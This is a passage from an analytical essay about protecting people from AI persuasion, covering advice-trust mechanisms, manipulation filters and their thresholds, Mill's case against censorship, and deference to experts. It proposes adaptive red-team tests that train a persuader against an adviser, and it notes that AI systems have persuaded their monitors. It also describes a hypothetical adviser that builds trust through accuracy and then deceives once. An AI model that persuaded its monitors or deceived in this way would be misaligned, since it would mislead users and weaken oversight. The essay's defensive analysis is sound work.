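The models could often distinguish harmful advice from helpful advice. When the researchers separately asked them to rate the recommended actions on a scale from −1 to 1, harmful advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. The models seem to have followed bad advice because they trusted the speaker and didn't evaluate the advice itself.

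Robinson and colleagues therefore kept the speaker's words away from the evaluation. One copy of the model extracts the recommended action, and another rates it without seeing the advice. A further copy chooses an action of its own. The system uses only the rating, *v*, to update λ, its estimate of how helpful the speaker is. It sets

probability of this rating from a helpful speaker = (1 + v) / 2,

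treats the remainder as the probability from a harmful one, and moves λ part of the way toward the value that Bayes' rule gives. When the advice conflicts with the model's own choice, the system follows the advice only if λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how well the model does alone.

For example, suppose λ starts at 0.5, τ is 0.7, and every suggestion gets a rating of 0.5. With the researchers' settings, λ rises to about 0.56, 0.62, 0.67 and then 0.72. The system overrules the speaker's first three suggestions and accepts the fourth.

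This design recovered 36.4 of the points that the models had lost to bad advice, but it also removed 17.2 of the points they had gained from good advice. Bad advice then lowered their scores by about 4 points, and good advice raised them by about 3, so the models would have done nearly as well by ignoring all advice. Robinson and colleagues explain that the models were already good at the tasks and had little to gain from listening, but we can't assume the same for a moral question that nobody has solved.

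An argument checker could use the same idea by having one copy of the model restate an argument in neutral terms and another test the restatement, much as Barnes's browser extension would remove the charisma from a video. But the copies might share blind spots. The method also suits actions better than arguments, because a model can judge a purchase without seeing the sales pitch but has to read a moral argument to judge it.

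A defensive AI that has been fooled may stay fooled for a while. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether models that changed their opinion kept the new one through eight unrelated exchanges. Persuasion tactics made lasting changes more common in a GPT model and a Mistral model, while a Llama model often kept a new opinion even when the persuader had used no tactic. Developers can avoid this by starting every check with a fresh copy of the AI. But a fresh copy has no record of earlier conversations, so it would miss that the persuader has returned to the same fear with Ruth every week since March.

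Some evidence about models that monitor others is encouraging. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, models read a team's conversations and decisions over 25 rounds and identified malicious behavior without task-specific information. Simple rules could not easily do this. However, AI systems have also persuaded the models assigned to monitor them. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues argue that existing safety tests don't measure how easily a model can be persuaded.

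### What an adaptive test would have to include

None of these experiments let the persuader practice against the defense. Tan and colleagues wrote their appeals in advance, and the fundraisers in AREG could respond to the consumer but had not trained to beat it. Robinson and colleagues warn that someone could use tests like theirs to train models to be more persuasive and harder to detect. An adaptive test of an adviser would deliberately train a persuader in this way, in a secure setting, before anyone else did.

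The persuader would need a copy of the adviser and its instructions, plus a fixed amount of practice. Researchers would report its success rate after 10, 1,000 and 100,000 practice attempts, since a single rate wouldn't show how quickly the protection weakens. The developers would then update the adviser, and the persuader would practice again. The persuader should be allowed to use selective facts, obfuscated arguments and direct appeals to the adviser, because any defense would look good against crude tricks alone.

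The listeners would have to be people, because the compliant AI listeners in the warden simulations made weak advisers look nearly as good as strong ones. Honest speakers would also have to get as much practice against the same adviser as dishonest ones. If dishonest speakers can learn to get past it, honest ones can learn to avoid setting off false alarms, so letting only one side practice would make the comparison unfair.

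The test would also have to be large. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent, which is too high if the persuader can try 100 times. Researchers would need around 6,000 failures in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate is no more than 0.05 percent, the level that would protect Ruth from such a persuader. They would also have to contact the misled listeners again months later to find out how many had recovered.

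On moral questions, researchers can't count how many people the persuader misled, but they can randomly assign it to argue for intervening in nature with some participants and against it with others. Since the two conclusions can't both be right, an adviser that works should bring the groups' final views closer together than they would be without one. Honest speakers would argue each side with other participants, so that researchers could tell whether the adviser weakened only the manipulation or made people harder to persuade of anything.

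## Whether filters would block valuable new ideas

An honest speaker who can practice against a filter may learn to avoid false alarms by making her arguments sound more conventional, but this is harder when the idea itself is unconventional. A filter that decides what Ruth hears could therefore be most likely to block the few arguments that ought to change her mind.

### Why a good idea can look like an attack

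Manipulative arguments and important new ideas share several visible features. They are unfamiliar, so a checker has no tested replies. They conflict with beliefs that most people consider settled, and they move some listeners strongly. They also often come from outsiders without expert endorsement. These are sensible grounds for suspicion, because most strange arguments from unknown people are wrong. A filter trained on past cases would probably learn to use these features.

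Suppose an unknown writer sends Ruth a sound argument that both sides of the debate about wild animals misunderstand what suffering is. The argument contradicts everything she has read and upsets her, so to a filter it would look much like the persuader's work.

### Abolitionist tracts and chlorine handwashing

Officials in the American South treated abolitionist arguments as an attack. In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed pamphlets to prominent Southern citizens, according to *The Post-Office Controversy* by Gillman, Graber and Whittington. On July 29 a group of men broke into the post office in Charleston, South Carolina, with a crowbar and took the pamphlets. They burned the pamphlets the next night in front of about 2,000 people, according to the historian Richard John on the history website Bunk.

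The city's postmaster, Huger, then in effect filtered the mail. He had guards bring incoming mail to his office, where he could remove "incendiary" publications and quarantine them, according to the Zinn Education Project. No law covered the matter. The postmaster general, Amos Kendall, refused to rebuke him and wrote that postal officers had a "higher" obligation to their communities. President Andrew Jackson wanted "severe penalties" for mailing publications "intended to instigate the slaves to insurrection", but the Senate declined to pass such a law, according to the Library of America (2016).

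A modern filter might have stopped the tracts too. They came from strangers in New York as part of a coordinated campaign, and they attacked slavery, on which the local economy depended. The society had addressed them to citizens, but Jackson described them as inciting slaves. A filter trained on Charleston officials' judgments of what counts as incitement would have classified them the same way.

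Ignaz Semmelweis's critics had better reasons. In June 1847 Semmelweis required doctors and students at a Vienna maternity clinic, who also performed autopsies, to wash their hands in chlorine because he believed that matter from corpses caused childbed fever. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) explain in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* that his supporters published the results too early. Over the first seven months, 3.04 percent of the mothers died, compared with a reported 5.6 percent earlier that year. Critics attributed the difference to chance and said that so little matter could not kill anyone.

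Both figures made the handwashing look less effective than it was. The earlier death rate was probably about 7.8 percent, because someone seems to have recorded 912 births in a month that had 312. The later rate included an outbreak that began with a patient who had an infected tumor, from which Semmelweis learned that living patients could also be a source. In 1848 the rate fell to 1.27 percent, but he didn't publish that result until 1861. A careful argument checker might have helped him by finding the error in the birth count. It would also have been right to report in 1847 that his theory was incomplete and his data uneven.

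Semmelweis's theory was also unwelcome, because it implied that doctors were spreading the disease, according to the paper *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*. But Lynøe and colleagues report that many doctors in Europe adopted the handwashing while rejecting the theory, so the popular story that everyone ignored him is wrong.

These cases show that people can mistake a great idea for a dangerous or worthless one, but not how often this happens. People remember the rejected ideas that proved right and forget the far larger number that were wrong. For example, Semmelweis also tested the idea that a priest's bell was frightening patients to death, but the death rate didn't change when he asked the priest to stop ringing it. Memory is also biased in the other direction, because nobody remembers a good idea that censors suppressed completely.

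### Choosing a threshold

A filter usually gives each message a suspicion score and blocks messages that score above a threshold. The following example uses invented numbers to show the effects of choosing different thresholds.

Suppose 10,000 new arguments appear in a year: 100 are manipulative, 10 are sound and would transform people's views, and the other 9,890 are ordinary. At its middle setting, the filter stops 90 percent of the manipulative arguments, 5 percent of the ordinary ones and 40 percent of the transformative ones, or about 589 arguments in total (90 + 494.5 + 4). The corresponding rates are 60, 1 and 10 percent at a looser setting, and 98, 20 and 80 percent at a stricter one.

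| Setting | Manipulative held | Ordinary held | Transformative held | Total held | Manipulative let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60 | 99 | 1 | 160 | 40 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 4 | 589 | 10 |
| Strict | 98 | 1,978 | 8 | 2,084 | 2 |

Tightening the filter from loose to middle stops 30 more manipulative arguments and loses three more transformative ones. Tightening it from middle to strict stops only eight more manipulative arguments and loses four more transformative ones. If losing one transformative idea does as much harm as letting through *v* manipulative arguments, and the ordinary arguments don't matter, the total harm is 40 + *v* at the loose setting, 10 + 4*v* at the middle one and 2 + 8*v* at the strict one. The strict setting is best when *v* is below 2, the middle one when it is between 2 and 10, and the loose one when it is above 10.

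Nobody knows *v* for a long reflection, where either mistake could be permanent.

People could review the arguments the filter holds. At an hour per argument, 589 arguments would take one person about 15 working weeks, or 147 hours for each transformative idea among them. An hour may not be enough. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms from reviews of scientific papers. The scientists needed about seven minutes per judgment, though each covered a single point about a paper close to their own specialty.

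The reviewers would also make mistakes. When two of the scientists rated the significance of the same criticism on a three-level scale, they agreed only 60 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues also cite two experiments at a major AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Suppose Ruth's reviewers release three of the four transformative ideas, but also a tenth of the manipulative arguments they review. The number of manipulative arguments that get through then rises from 10 to 19.

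The 40 percent is the hardest number to estimate. If developers tested a filter on ten transformative ideas and it stopped four, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. They would also need ideas whose value people already recognize, such as abolition, and a current model has already learned from its training text that slavery was wrong. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before 1835 and check whether it stopped the abolitionists' pamphlets.

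### Whether language models underrate new ideas

Most of the available evidence comes from AI systems that review scientific papers. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, compared nine open-weight models' scores for papers with human reviewers' scores and with what happened to the papers after publication. One of their measures, the disruption index, is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. More disruptive papers tended to receive slightly lower scores from human reviewers, with a correlation of −0.09. The correlation was stronger, at −0.21, for gpt-oss-120b, one of the best models.

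A critic of filters would expect this pattern, but it is weak, since a correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in scores. On a separate measure of novelty, most of the models gave slightly higher scores to more novel papers, while human reviewers gave lower ones. The models were also far too generous overall, with average scores between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10. They made their largest errors on the papers that people rated worst, so a filter with this fault would let too much through.

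Some cases resemble that of Semmelweis. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes papers that a conference chose for oral presentation although an AI reviewer had scored them low. The AI had found real flaws, such as a theory whose assumptions didn't match practice, but the human reviewers forgave these flaws because of what the papers contributed. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers kept giving some human-written papers low scores through several rounds of simulated revision. Expert reviewers had given these papers middling scores, and one of the papers had been good enough for a leading conference.

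Other results suggest that models judge novelty poorly in general but aren't consistently biased against it. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models avoid extreme ratings, so they rarely call an idea highly novel or not novel at all. According to *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025), models tend to overlook novelty when listing a paper's weaknesses. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), some models correctly recognized an idea as old, then called it new after reading five related papers that didn't fully cover it.

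Some evidence also points against a strong bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether the training that makes a model's own stories more predictable also makes it prefer predictable stories by others. It barely did, although the models were small. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, had a system extract a paper's claims, find related work and compare the two step by step. The system agreed with human reviewers' conclusions about novelty for 75.3 percent of 182 submissions. But agreement with human reviewers is a limited standard, because a system that agreed with the experts of 1847 would have rejected Semmelweis's theory.

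Developers therefore have some reason to worry about a bias against disruptive ideas, but not enough evidence to quantify it. None of these experiments tested manipulation filters or used moral arguments.

### Mill's argument against silencing opinions

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the best-known case against blocking ideas. Mill argues that silencing a true opinion denies people the chance to correct an error, and that silencing a false one denies them the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged. Even a filter that stopped only bad arguments would do the second harm, because Ruth would never find out what was wrong with them.

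Mill adds that people who refuse to hear an opinion treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. He gives the example of Marcus Aurelius, who he thinks had better grounds than almost any other ruler for trusting his own judgment. The emperor still persecuted Christianity because he believed it would tear society apart.

Mill argues that human judgment deserves trust only because discussion and experience can correct its errors. People may therefore rely on a belief that has survived every attempt to refute it, but they have no right to prevent those attempts. This is his reply to the objection that governments have to act on fallible judgment all the time, for instance when they set taxes or go to war.

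The recovery model leads to the same conclusion. If a filter halves the rate at which people are misled, but also blocks arguments that would have changed their minds and so halves the rate at which they recover, the share of people misled stays the same.

A defender of filters could answer that filters judge an argument's methods, not its conclusion. Mill responds to a similar argument for banning opinions because they are harmful rather than false. He points out that whether an opinion is harmful is as open to dispute as whether it is true. People can also dispute whether an argument is manipulative, as Huger's use of "incendiary" shows.

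A better answer is that Ruth chose the filter herself. Mill objects to deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, and Ruth is deciding only for herself. But she can't know which arguments she has agreed to miss. Mill also thought that the only way to become wise is to listen to people of every variety of opinion.

Rossi's *In Defense of Mill* (2020) argues that critics misread Mill when they accuse him, as they often do, of assuming that good ideas win. Mill's text supports Rossi. Mill calls it a "pleasant" falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution, and he lists religious movements that persecution destroyed. He claims only that people will usually keep rediscovering a suppressed truth until it reappears at a favorable time. A filter that applied the same rule for centuries might prevent such a time from ever coming. Semmelweis was more optimistic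 than Mill, and left attacks on his work unanswered for years because he trusted time to "break a path for the truth".

The most serious difficulty in applying Mill to AI is that he was thinking of human speakers. He limits his principle to people "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion", which assumes persuaders of roughly human ability and listeners who have time to answer them. Ruth doesn't have an equal discussion with an AI that makes claims faster than she can check them and has rehearsed against thousands of simulated listeners. Grosshanten (2026) makes a related criticism about political misinformation in *The Marketplace of Ideas at the Anocratic Fork*. The usual remedy for bad speech is more speech, which assumes that replies are available and effective, that both sides can use them equally, and that listeners can tell truth from falsehood.

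This is a good reason not to apply Mill's conclusion to AI unchanged. But a more capable persuader makes manipulation more dangerous without making it easier for a filter to recognize. Exceptions for people who can't discuss things as equals are also easy to abuse. Mill used his own exception to defend despotism over peoples he called "barbarians". If Ruth's discussion with the persuader is unequal, giving her more help and time would be closer to the spirit of Mill's argument than removing the persuader's argument.

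### Filters that lose fewer good ideas

A filter doesn't have to delete what it stops. The table below starts from the middle setting and compares four ways of recovering transformative ideas, again with invented numbers. The human reviewers are as accurate as before. The second AI is as accurate as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first's. A warning halves an argument's effect on readers whether or not the argument deserves the warning, so two warned arguments count as one.

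| Change | Transformative ideas recovered | Extra manipulative arguments let through | Extra manipulative arguments per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the loose setting | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Human review of everything held | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Appeal to a second AI | 2.4 | 9 | 3.8 |
| Warn instead of blocking | 2 | 45 | 22.5 |

On these assumptions, a second look at the held arguments recovers good ideas with much less extra harm than a looser threshold. Warnings do badly because they let all 90 manipulative arguments reach readers. If a warning removed 78 percent of a manipulative argument's effect, as DISARM did with inside information, the extra harm would fall from 45 to about 20.

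Ruth can overrule a warning, which is an advantage the table leaves out. Huger, for example, could have delivered the tracts with a note attached. But whoever writes the warnings can use them to stigmatize an opponent, and even well-meant warnings can make honest speakers less successful, as the warden experiment suggested. A persuader can also tell Ruth in advance that the filter will flag its message because powerful people fear it, so that the warning seems to confirm the message.

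Holding an argument for review, or releasing it to a small group first, keeps it from being lost for good, unless nobody ever gets to it. Huger's quarantine had no deadline, which made it hard to tell from a ban. A rule that releases everything after 90 days unless a reviewer objects would prevent indefinite holds, but a persuader could exploit it by flooding the queue. If reviewers can read 600 arguments in that time and the persuader submits thousands of suspicious ones, most of its messages will go out unread. Limiting how many arguments each sender can have in the queue would help, provided the persuader can't create fake senders.

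A filter could also deliver a suspicious argument restated in neutral words, much as Barnes's browser extension would. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) proposes a test, meant for AI judges of scientific ideas, that developers could use to check whether a filter needs this help. It treats an idea *I* as a combination of substance *S* and presentation style *T*, changes only the style to get a new version *Iₚ*, and measures the change in the judge's score:

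Δ = J(Iₚ, K) − J(I, K),

where *J* is the score and *K* is the background information the judge has. If Δ is close to zero, the judge is ignoring style. A filter that stops an abolitionist sermon but passes the same case as a dry memo is reacting to the preaching.

Restating can lose substance too. Wiecek's *Civil Liberties and the Antislavery Controversy* reports that the society's mailings included illustrated periodicals, and a picture of a whipping may show a reader something about slavery that a neutral summary doesn't. A new idea may also need new words, and an AI could easily translate it into the nearest familiar idea, which readers have already rejected. Letting the author approve the restatement would reduce both problems. But the restatement would still contain any misleading selection of true facts, because that selection is part of the substance. And anyone who controls the restating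 can make an argument they dislike sound weak.

An appeal would recover none of the four transformative ideas if the second reviewer made all the same mistakes as the first. Using another company's model may not be enough to prevent this. Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When they paired each criticism from one AI with each criticism from another, about 21 percent of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3 percent for two human reviewers. The human reviews were about twice as long, which lowers their figure, but correcting for length would raise it only to about 6 percent.

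A human and an AI made the same point in about 5 percent of pairs, so a person would be a more independent second reviewer than another AI. According to the scientists, the AI reviewers' most common fault was treating normal practice in the field as a serious flaw. A human specialist could correct that, but might also defend the field's mistakes.

Persuaders can appeal too, and an organized campaign will appeal every rejection, whereas a lone author may give up after the first. A deposit, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would discourage mass appeals but would also favor people with money. Persuaders could also use detailed explanations of appeal decisions to learn how to get past the filter.

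Finally, the filter's operator could publish the arguments it withheld and its reasons. Outsiders could then check whether it was blocking one side of a debate more than the other, and someone might recognize an argument whose value the reviewers had missed. This comes closest to meeting Mill's demand that people be free to challenge a judgment. But a complete public list would give persuaders thousands of examples to practice on, and some people would read the arguments because they had been withheld. The operator could instead publish statistics immediately and the arguments a year later.

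Alternatively, the withheld arguments could go into a library that Ruth can visit whenever she likes, with her adviser reading along. She could still read any of them, but she would no longer encounter them when she was tired or in a hurry. A persuader would need some other way to convince her to visit the library.

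## Judging an argument by its source or by its content

If Ruth visits the library of withheld arguments, she will find some that are sound and some that a persuader built to look sound. If she can't tell them apart, she may do better to ignore their content and ask who wrote them. People routinely do this with medicine and engineering. For this to work in a long reflection, people would need to recognize trustworthy sources even when AI can easily imitate them.

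### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) argues that it would be a terrible idea for most people to accept the conclusion of every valid argument they hear. The essay begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept a valid argument's conclusion even when it is unpopular or inconvenient, and Alexander agreed at first.

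He had learned this from reading pseudohistory when he was young. A book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, seemed obviously right to him. The rebuttals also seemed obviously right when he read them, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other crackpots and found them about as convincing as Velikovsky, although their theories contradicted each other. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe what the archaeology professors believed. If someone now gives him a good argument that the Bronze Age was completely different, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

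Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and sets it aside mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks that people whom any clever talker could argue into anything are right to reject every conclusion that sounds weird. This protects them from swindlers, but it also keeps them wherever they started, even if they started in a circle where it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

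Now that AI out-argues elite debaters, nearly everyone is in the position of the person whom a clever talker could argue into anything.

### When a convincing argument carries no information

Alexander points out that his refusal follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let H be a claim, and let E be the event that Ruth hears a case for H and finds it convincing. Then

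odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often Ruth would find the case convincing if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a persuader argues for 100 claims, of which 40 are true, and can make a convincing case for 90 percent of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones. Ruth is then convinced by the case for 36 true claims and 54 false ones. Of the claims that convinced her, 40 percent are true, the same share as among all 100. The likelihood ratio is 1, so finding the persuader's case convincing should not change how likely she thinks a claim is to be true.

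Now suppose false claims are harder to defend, and the persuader can make a convincing case for only 30 percent of them. Ruth is then convinced of 36 true claims and 18 false ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a convincing case should raise her belief from 40 to 67 percent. An unconvincing case should lower it to about 9 percent, because only four of the 46 claims that fail to convince her are true.

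A persuader can remove most of this information by testing its arguments before using them. If it writes five independent arguments for each claim and shows Ruth only one that worked on test listeners, it will have a convincing argument for nearly every true claim and for 83 percent of the false ones (1 − 0.7⁵). The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 1.2, or to 1.03 if it writes ten arguments for each claim.

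The table compares these cases with the success rates that Jones and colleagues measured for human and AI advisers. In every row, Ruth starts 40 percent sure of the claim.

| Who is arguing | Convincing if true | Convincing if false | Likelihood ratio | Ruth's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader equally good on both sides | 90% | 90% | 1 | 40% |
| Persuader that is worse at defending falsehoods | 90% | 30% | 3 | 67% |
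| The same persuader, using the best of five drafts | Nearly 100% | 83% | 1.2 | 44% |
| Human advisers (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 57% |
| GPT-5 (Jones and colleagues) | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 45% |

If the gap between humans and GPT-5 is real, Ruth should learn much less from being convinced by an AI than by a person.

A likelihood ratio of 1 applies to the feeling of being convinced, not to everything in the argument. If the persuader cites a vaccine trial and Ruth looks up the result, what she learns doesn't depend on the persuader's skill, although the persuader chose the trial.

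### Deferring to experts

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2005) reaches a similar policy by comparing how reliable different methods are. He considers an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a public controversy, such as gun control. She can adopt the view of most experts (he calls this credulity), give up on finding the answer (skepticism), or weigh the arguments herself without considering who made them (critical thinking). Teachers usually recommend critical thinking.

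He thinks reasoning through a question oneself is rarely the best choice. If one instrument is right 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent, anyone who could use only one would pick the first, even if the second were her own eyes. When the experts agree, someone who thinks the matter through and reaches a different answer is more likely to be wrong than they are. When they disagree, people who know more than she does have failed to settle the question, so she has little reason to trust her own answer.

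Huemer adds a puzzle about a student who has passed a critical thinking course, studied a hard question in ethical theory and reached a conclusion. Few professors would adopt the conclusion on the student's word. But if the student's method is too unreliable for the professor to trust the result, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

He allows exceptions for decisions in someone's private life, where there is no panel of experts, and for cases where experts are so biased that an ordinary person who thinks carefully does better. But that person needs a reason to believe that the experts are more biased than she is.

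Experts disagree about wild animals, so Huemer would advise Ruth to suspend judgment. But even if everyone else waited for the experts to agree, the experts would still have to examine the arguments. Huemer accepts this and addresses his own argument to professional philosophers, who he thinks should judge it on its merits.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) explains how someone can be rational in believing what she can't check. Suppose person A has evidence for a claim and person B doesn't, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for it. B's reasons concern A's competence and don't strengthen the case for the claim, but they can make B's belief rational. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Nobody could know what the article reports without relying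 on other people's evidence.

Hardwig concludes from this that a layperson may raise objections but has to let the experts decide whether they are good ones, even if an objection still seems good to her after the experts have rejected it. She can refuse to defer if she has reason to think the experts are biased, lying, protecting their colleagues or giving in to pressure.

Two of his conditions limit how much this can help Ruth. He discusses only claims for which there is evidence, and a chain of people relying on each other has to end with someone who has that evidence. The chain for the number of fish larvae that die ends with people who have counted them, but the chain for the claim that a larva's death matters morally may end with someone's intuition, which could be no better than Ruth's.

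### Five ways to choose between experts

Ruth may also face two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between them without becoming an expert herself. He wrote before AI could produce fluent arguments, apparent agreement and false credentials with almost no effort, and these weaken some of his tests more than others.

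The most obvious test is to listen to the experts argue. Ruth usually can't check their technical claims, but Goldman thinks she can learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other can't, the first probably knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those too. AI can reply instantly on either side of any question, so Ruth can no longer learn anything from speed. She can still learn from an unanswered objection, but those will be rare if both sides use AI that always finds a reply.

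Counting the other experts on each side works only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but adds nothing to his word. If X and Y are the events that two people endorse H, the likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

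If the second person is just as likely to follow the first when H is false as when it is true, the second fraction is 1 and has no effect.

Suppose a biologist endorses 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. If Ruth starts at even odds, the biologist's endorsement should raise her belief to 80 percent. A second biologist who is equally good and works from separate data raises it to 94 percent, while a thousand followers who only repeat the first biologist's view leave it at 80. An AI can invent a thousand biologists with different names, writing styles and minor disagreements, so that they look independent. Counting experts is therefore useful only if Ruth can find out how each of them reached their view, which the politician whose six sources all traced back to one AI had not done.

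Goldman treats degrees, licenses and ratings as another form of agreement, since institutions certify people who have mastered what the institutions consider fundamental. Anyone can now forge a convincing diploma, but a university can still confirm a real one, so credentials remain useful if Ruth can reach the issuer through a channel the persuader doesn't control. Credentials are still only as reliable as their issuer, and they help little with moral questions, because a doctorate in philosophy shows that someone argues well but doesn't show that their conclusions are right.

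We can often learn what an expert stands to gain more easily than how much she knows. Goldman cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, but a gap that large is a good reason for caution. With an AI, the relevant interests are those of whoever trained it or wrote its instructions, and a persuader will try to hide them. Checking for such interests still works where the law or the platform forces persuaders to disclose them.

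Goldman thinks that experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can assess some of these records themselves, because some claims become easy to check with time. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one occurs. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for people they have trained, which gives credentials some support.

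Track records also hold up best against AI, because fluent text can't make a predicted eclipse happen. A persuader can still tamper with the record. It could open 1,024 accounts, have each give a different set of answers to the same ten yes-or-no questions, and delete the 1,023 that made a mistake. The remaining account would have a perfect record by luck. Ruth should therefore look for records that the speaker can't edit, and for success on questions with many possible answers. Goldman's example is a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines, who would almost never find the right one by guessing.

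Moral questions offer the least of this evidence. No one in Santa Fe will ever be able to observe whether a larva's death matters. Ruth can check whether a moral thinker's facts are right, or whether people who adopt the thinker's views still hold them ten years later, but people can hold a terrible view for generations without regretting it.

### How a persuader can exploit trust

A persuader can also change whom Ruth trusts before it argues for anything. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles*, distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear the other side, perhaps by accident, from echo chambers, where they may hear it but have learned to distrust everyone outside. Evidence can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. Aeon's *Why it's as hard to escape an echo chamber*, a version of the argument for general readers, compares echo chambers to cults, which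 narrow their members' trust to a few insiders.

Hardwig allows a layperson to reject experts who are biased or protecting each other, and a persuasive AI can exploit these exceptions by making such an accusation against every biologist in the field. Suppose it convinces Ruth that biologists would deny that larvae feel pain whether or not it were true, because the fishing industry pays them. She will then assign their denial a likelihood ratio of 1 and ignore it. She would be reasoning just as Alexander recommends, but applying the method to experts she should trust. Nguyen thinks that people in an echo chamber can reason virtuously and still go wrong, and that they may need a radical reboot of their beliefs to escape. A defensive AI that only sent Ruth more papers by biologists might make things worse.

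Another danger is a source that builds trust by being accurate and then uses that trust to deceive once. Suppose that of 100 advisers, 60 are accurate and honest, 39 are careless, and one is accurate until it gets a question important enough to lie about. Ruth tests them on a thousand factual questions and drops the careless ones. The deceiver is now one of 61 advisers instead of one of 100, so she is slightly more likely to pick it. More testing won't help, because the deceiver's record looks the same as an honest adviser's.

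Reputation still discourages lying when the liar has something to lose. If an adviser's reputation is worth $10 million and a lie has an 80 percent chance of being exposed, lying costs $8 million on average, so it pays only when the gain is larger. This protects Ruth reasonably well in everyday matters, but much less on a moral question, where nobody may ever expose the lie, or in a decision that causes lock-in, after which the adviser may not need her trust again.

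Judging by source also excludes people who are not yet known. Ruth would never read the unknown writer with a sound new argument about suffering, because that writer has no record, credentials or allies. A resident of Charleston in 1835 who trusted the city's officials would likewise have ignored the abolitionist tracts. Willard (1990) argues in *Authority* that deferring to authorities is presumptively rational but forecloses debate, and that asking every citizen to master every complex field is no solution. If each generation of experts certified only successors who agreed with them, the opinions held at the start of a long reflection could persist for centuries.

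In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability. Vaidya thinks part of its value lies in forming and using a "critical identity". This objection has some force in Ruth's case because she is partly trying to work out what she cares about. If she adopted the right view of wild animals on someone else's word, she might not understand it well enough to apply it to a new case or notice when it stopped fitting.

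### Combining the two methods

Ruth can combine the two methods by taking facts from sources with good records and examining the inferences herself. In the persuader's argument about wild animals, she would rely on population biologists for how many die young. She can see for herself that many painful deaths don't prove that nature contains more suffering than happiness. This approach works for short steps, which an ordinary person may judge nearly as well as an expert, but not for a chain of 100 steps with a hidden flaw.

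Huemer warns against compromises in which people weigh the experts' opinions together with their own impression of the evidence, because an ordinary person's impression should count for very little and she will be tempted to give it too much weight. His example of two instruments shows how little she would gain by including it. Suppose Ruth uses both instruments on a yes-or-no question with even odds, and their errors are independent. The better instrument is right 80 percent of the time (a likelihood ratio of 4) and the worse one 60 percent (a ratio of 1.5). If they agree, their answer is about 86 percent likely to be right. If they disagree, the better one's answer is still about 73 percent likely to be right. So the worse instrument should never change her answer, though a disagreement can give her reason to be less sure and wait.

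AI could make sources much easier to check. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a provenance tool that would break a document into separate claims, trace each one through its citations to the original data, and score the reliability of every link. It would look for circular citations and for groups that cite each other to seem credible. Ruth needs this information to tell a thousand independent biologists from a thousand copies of one biologist. AI outputs that don't give their sources would count as weak evidence.

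Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that errors could accumulate. If the tool gets each link right 95 percent of the time, it will trace a ten-link chain without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. A moral claim is also likely to lead back to somebody's judgment rather than to data.

Forethought also proposes public reliability scores. A tool would collect a public figure's past statements and sort a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check whether the claims matched primary sources, the predictions came true and the figure kept the promises. Ruth could then see that someone is reliable about fish but overconfident about economics. Assessing one person might cost anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers use the same assessment.

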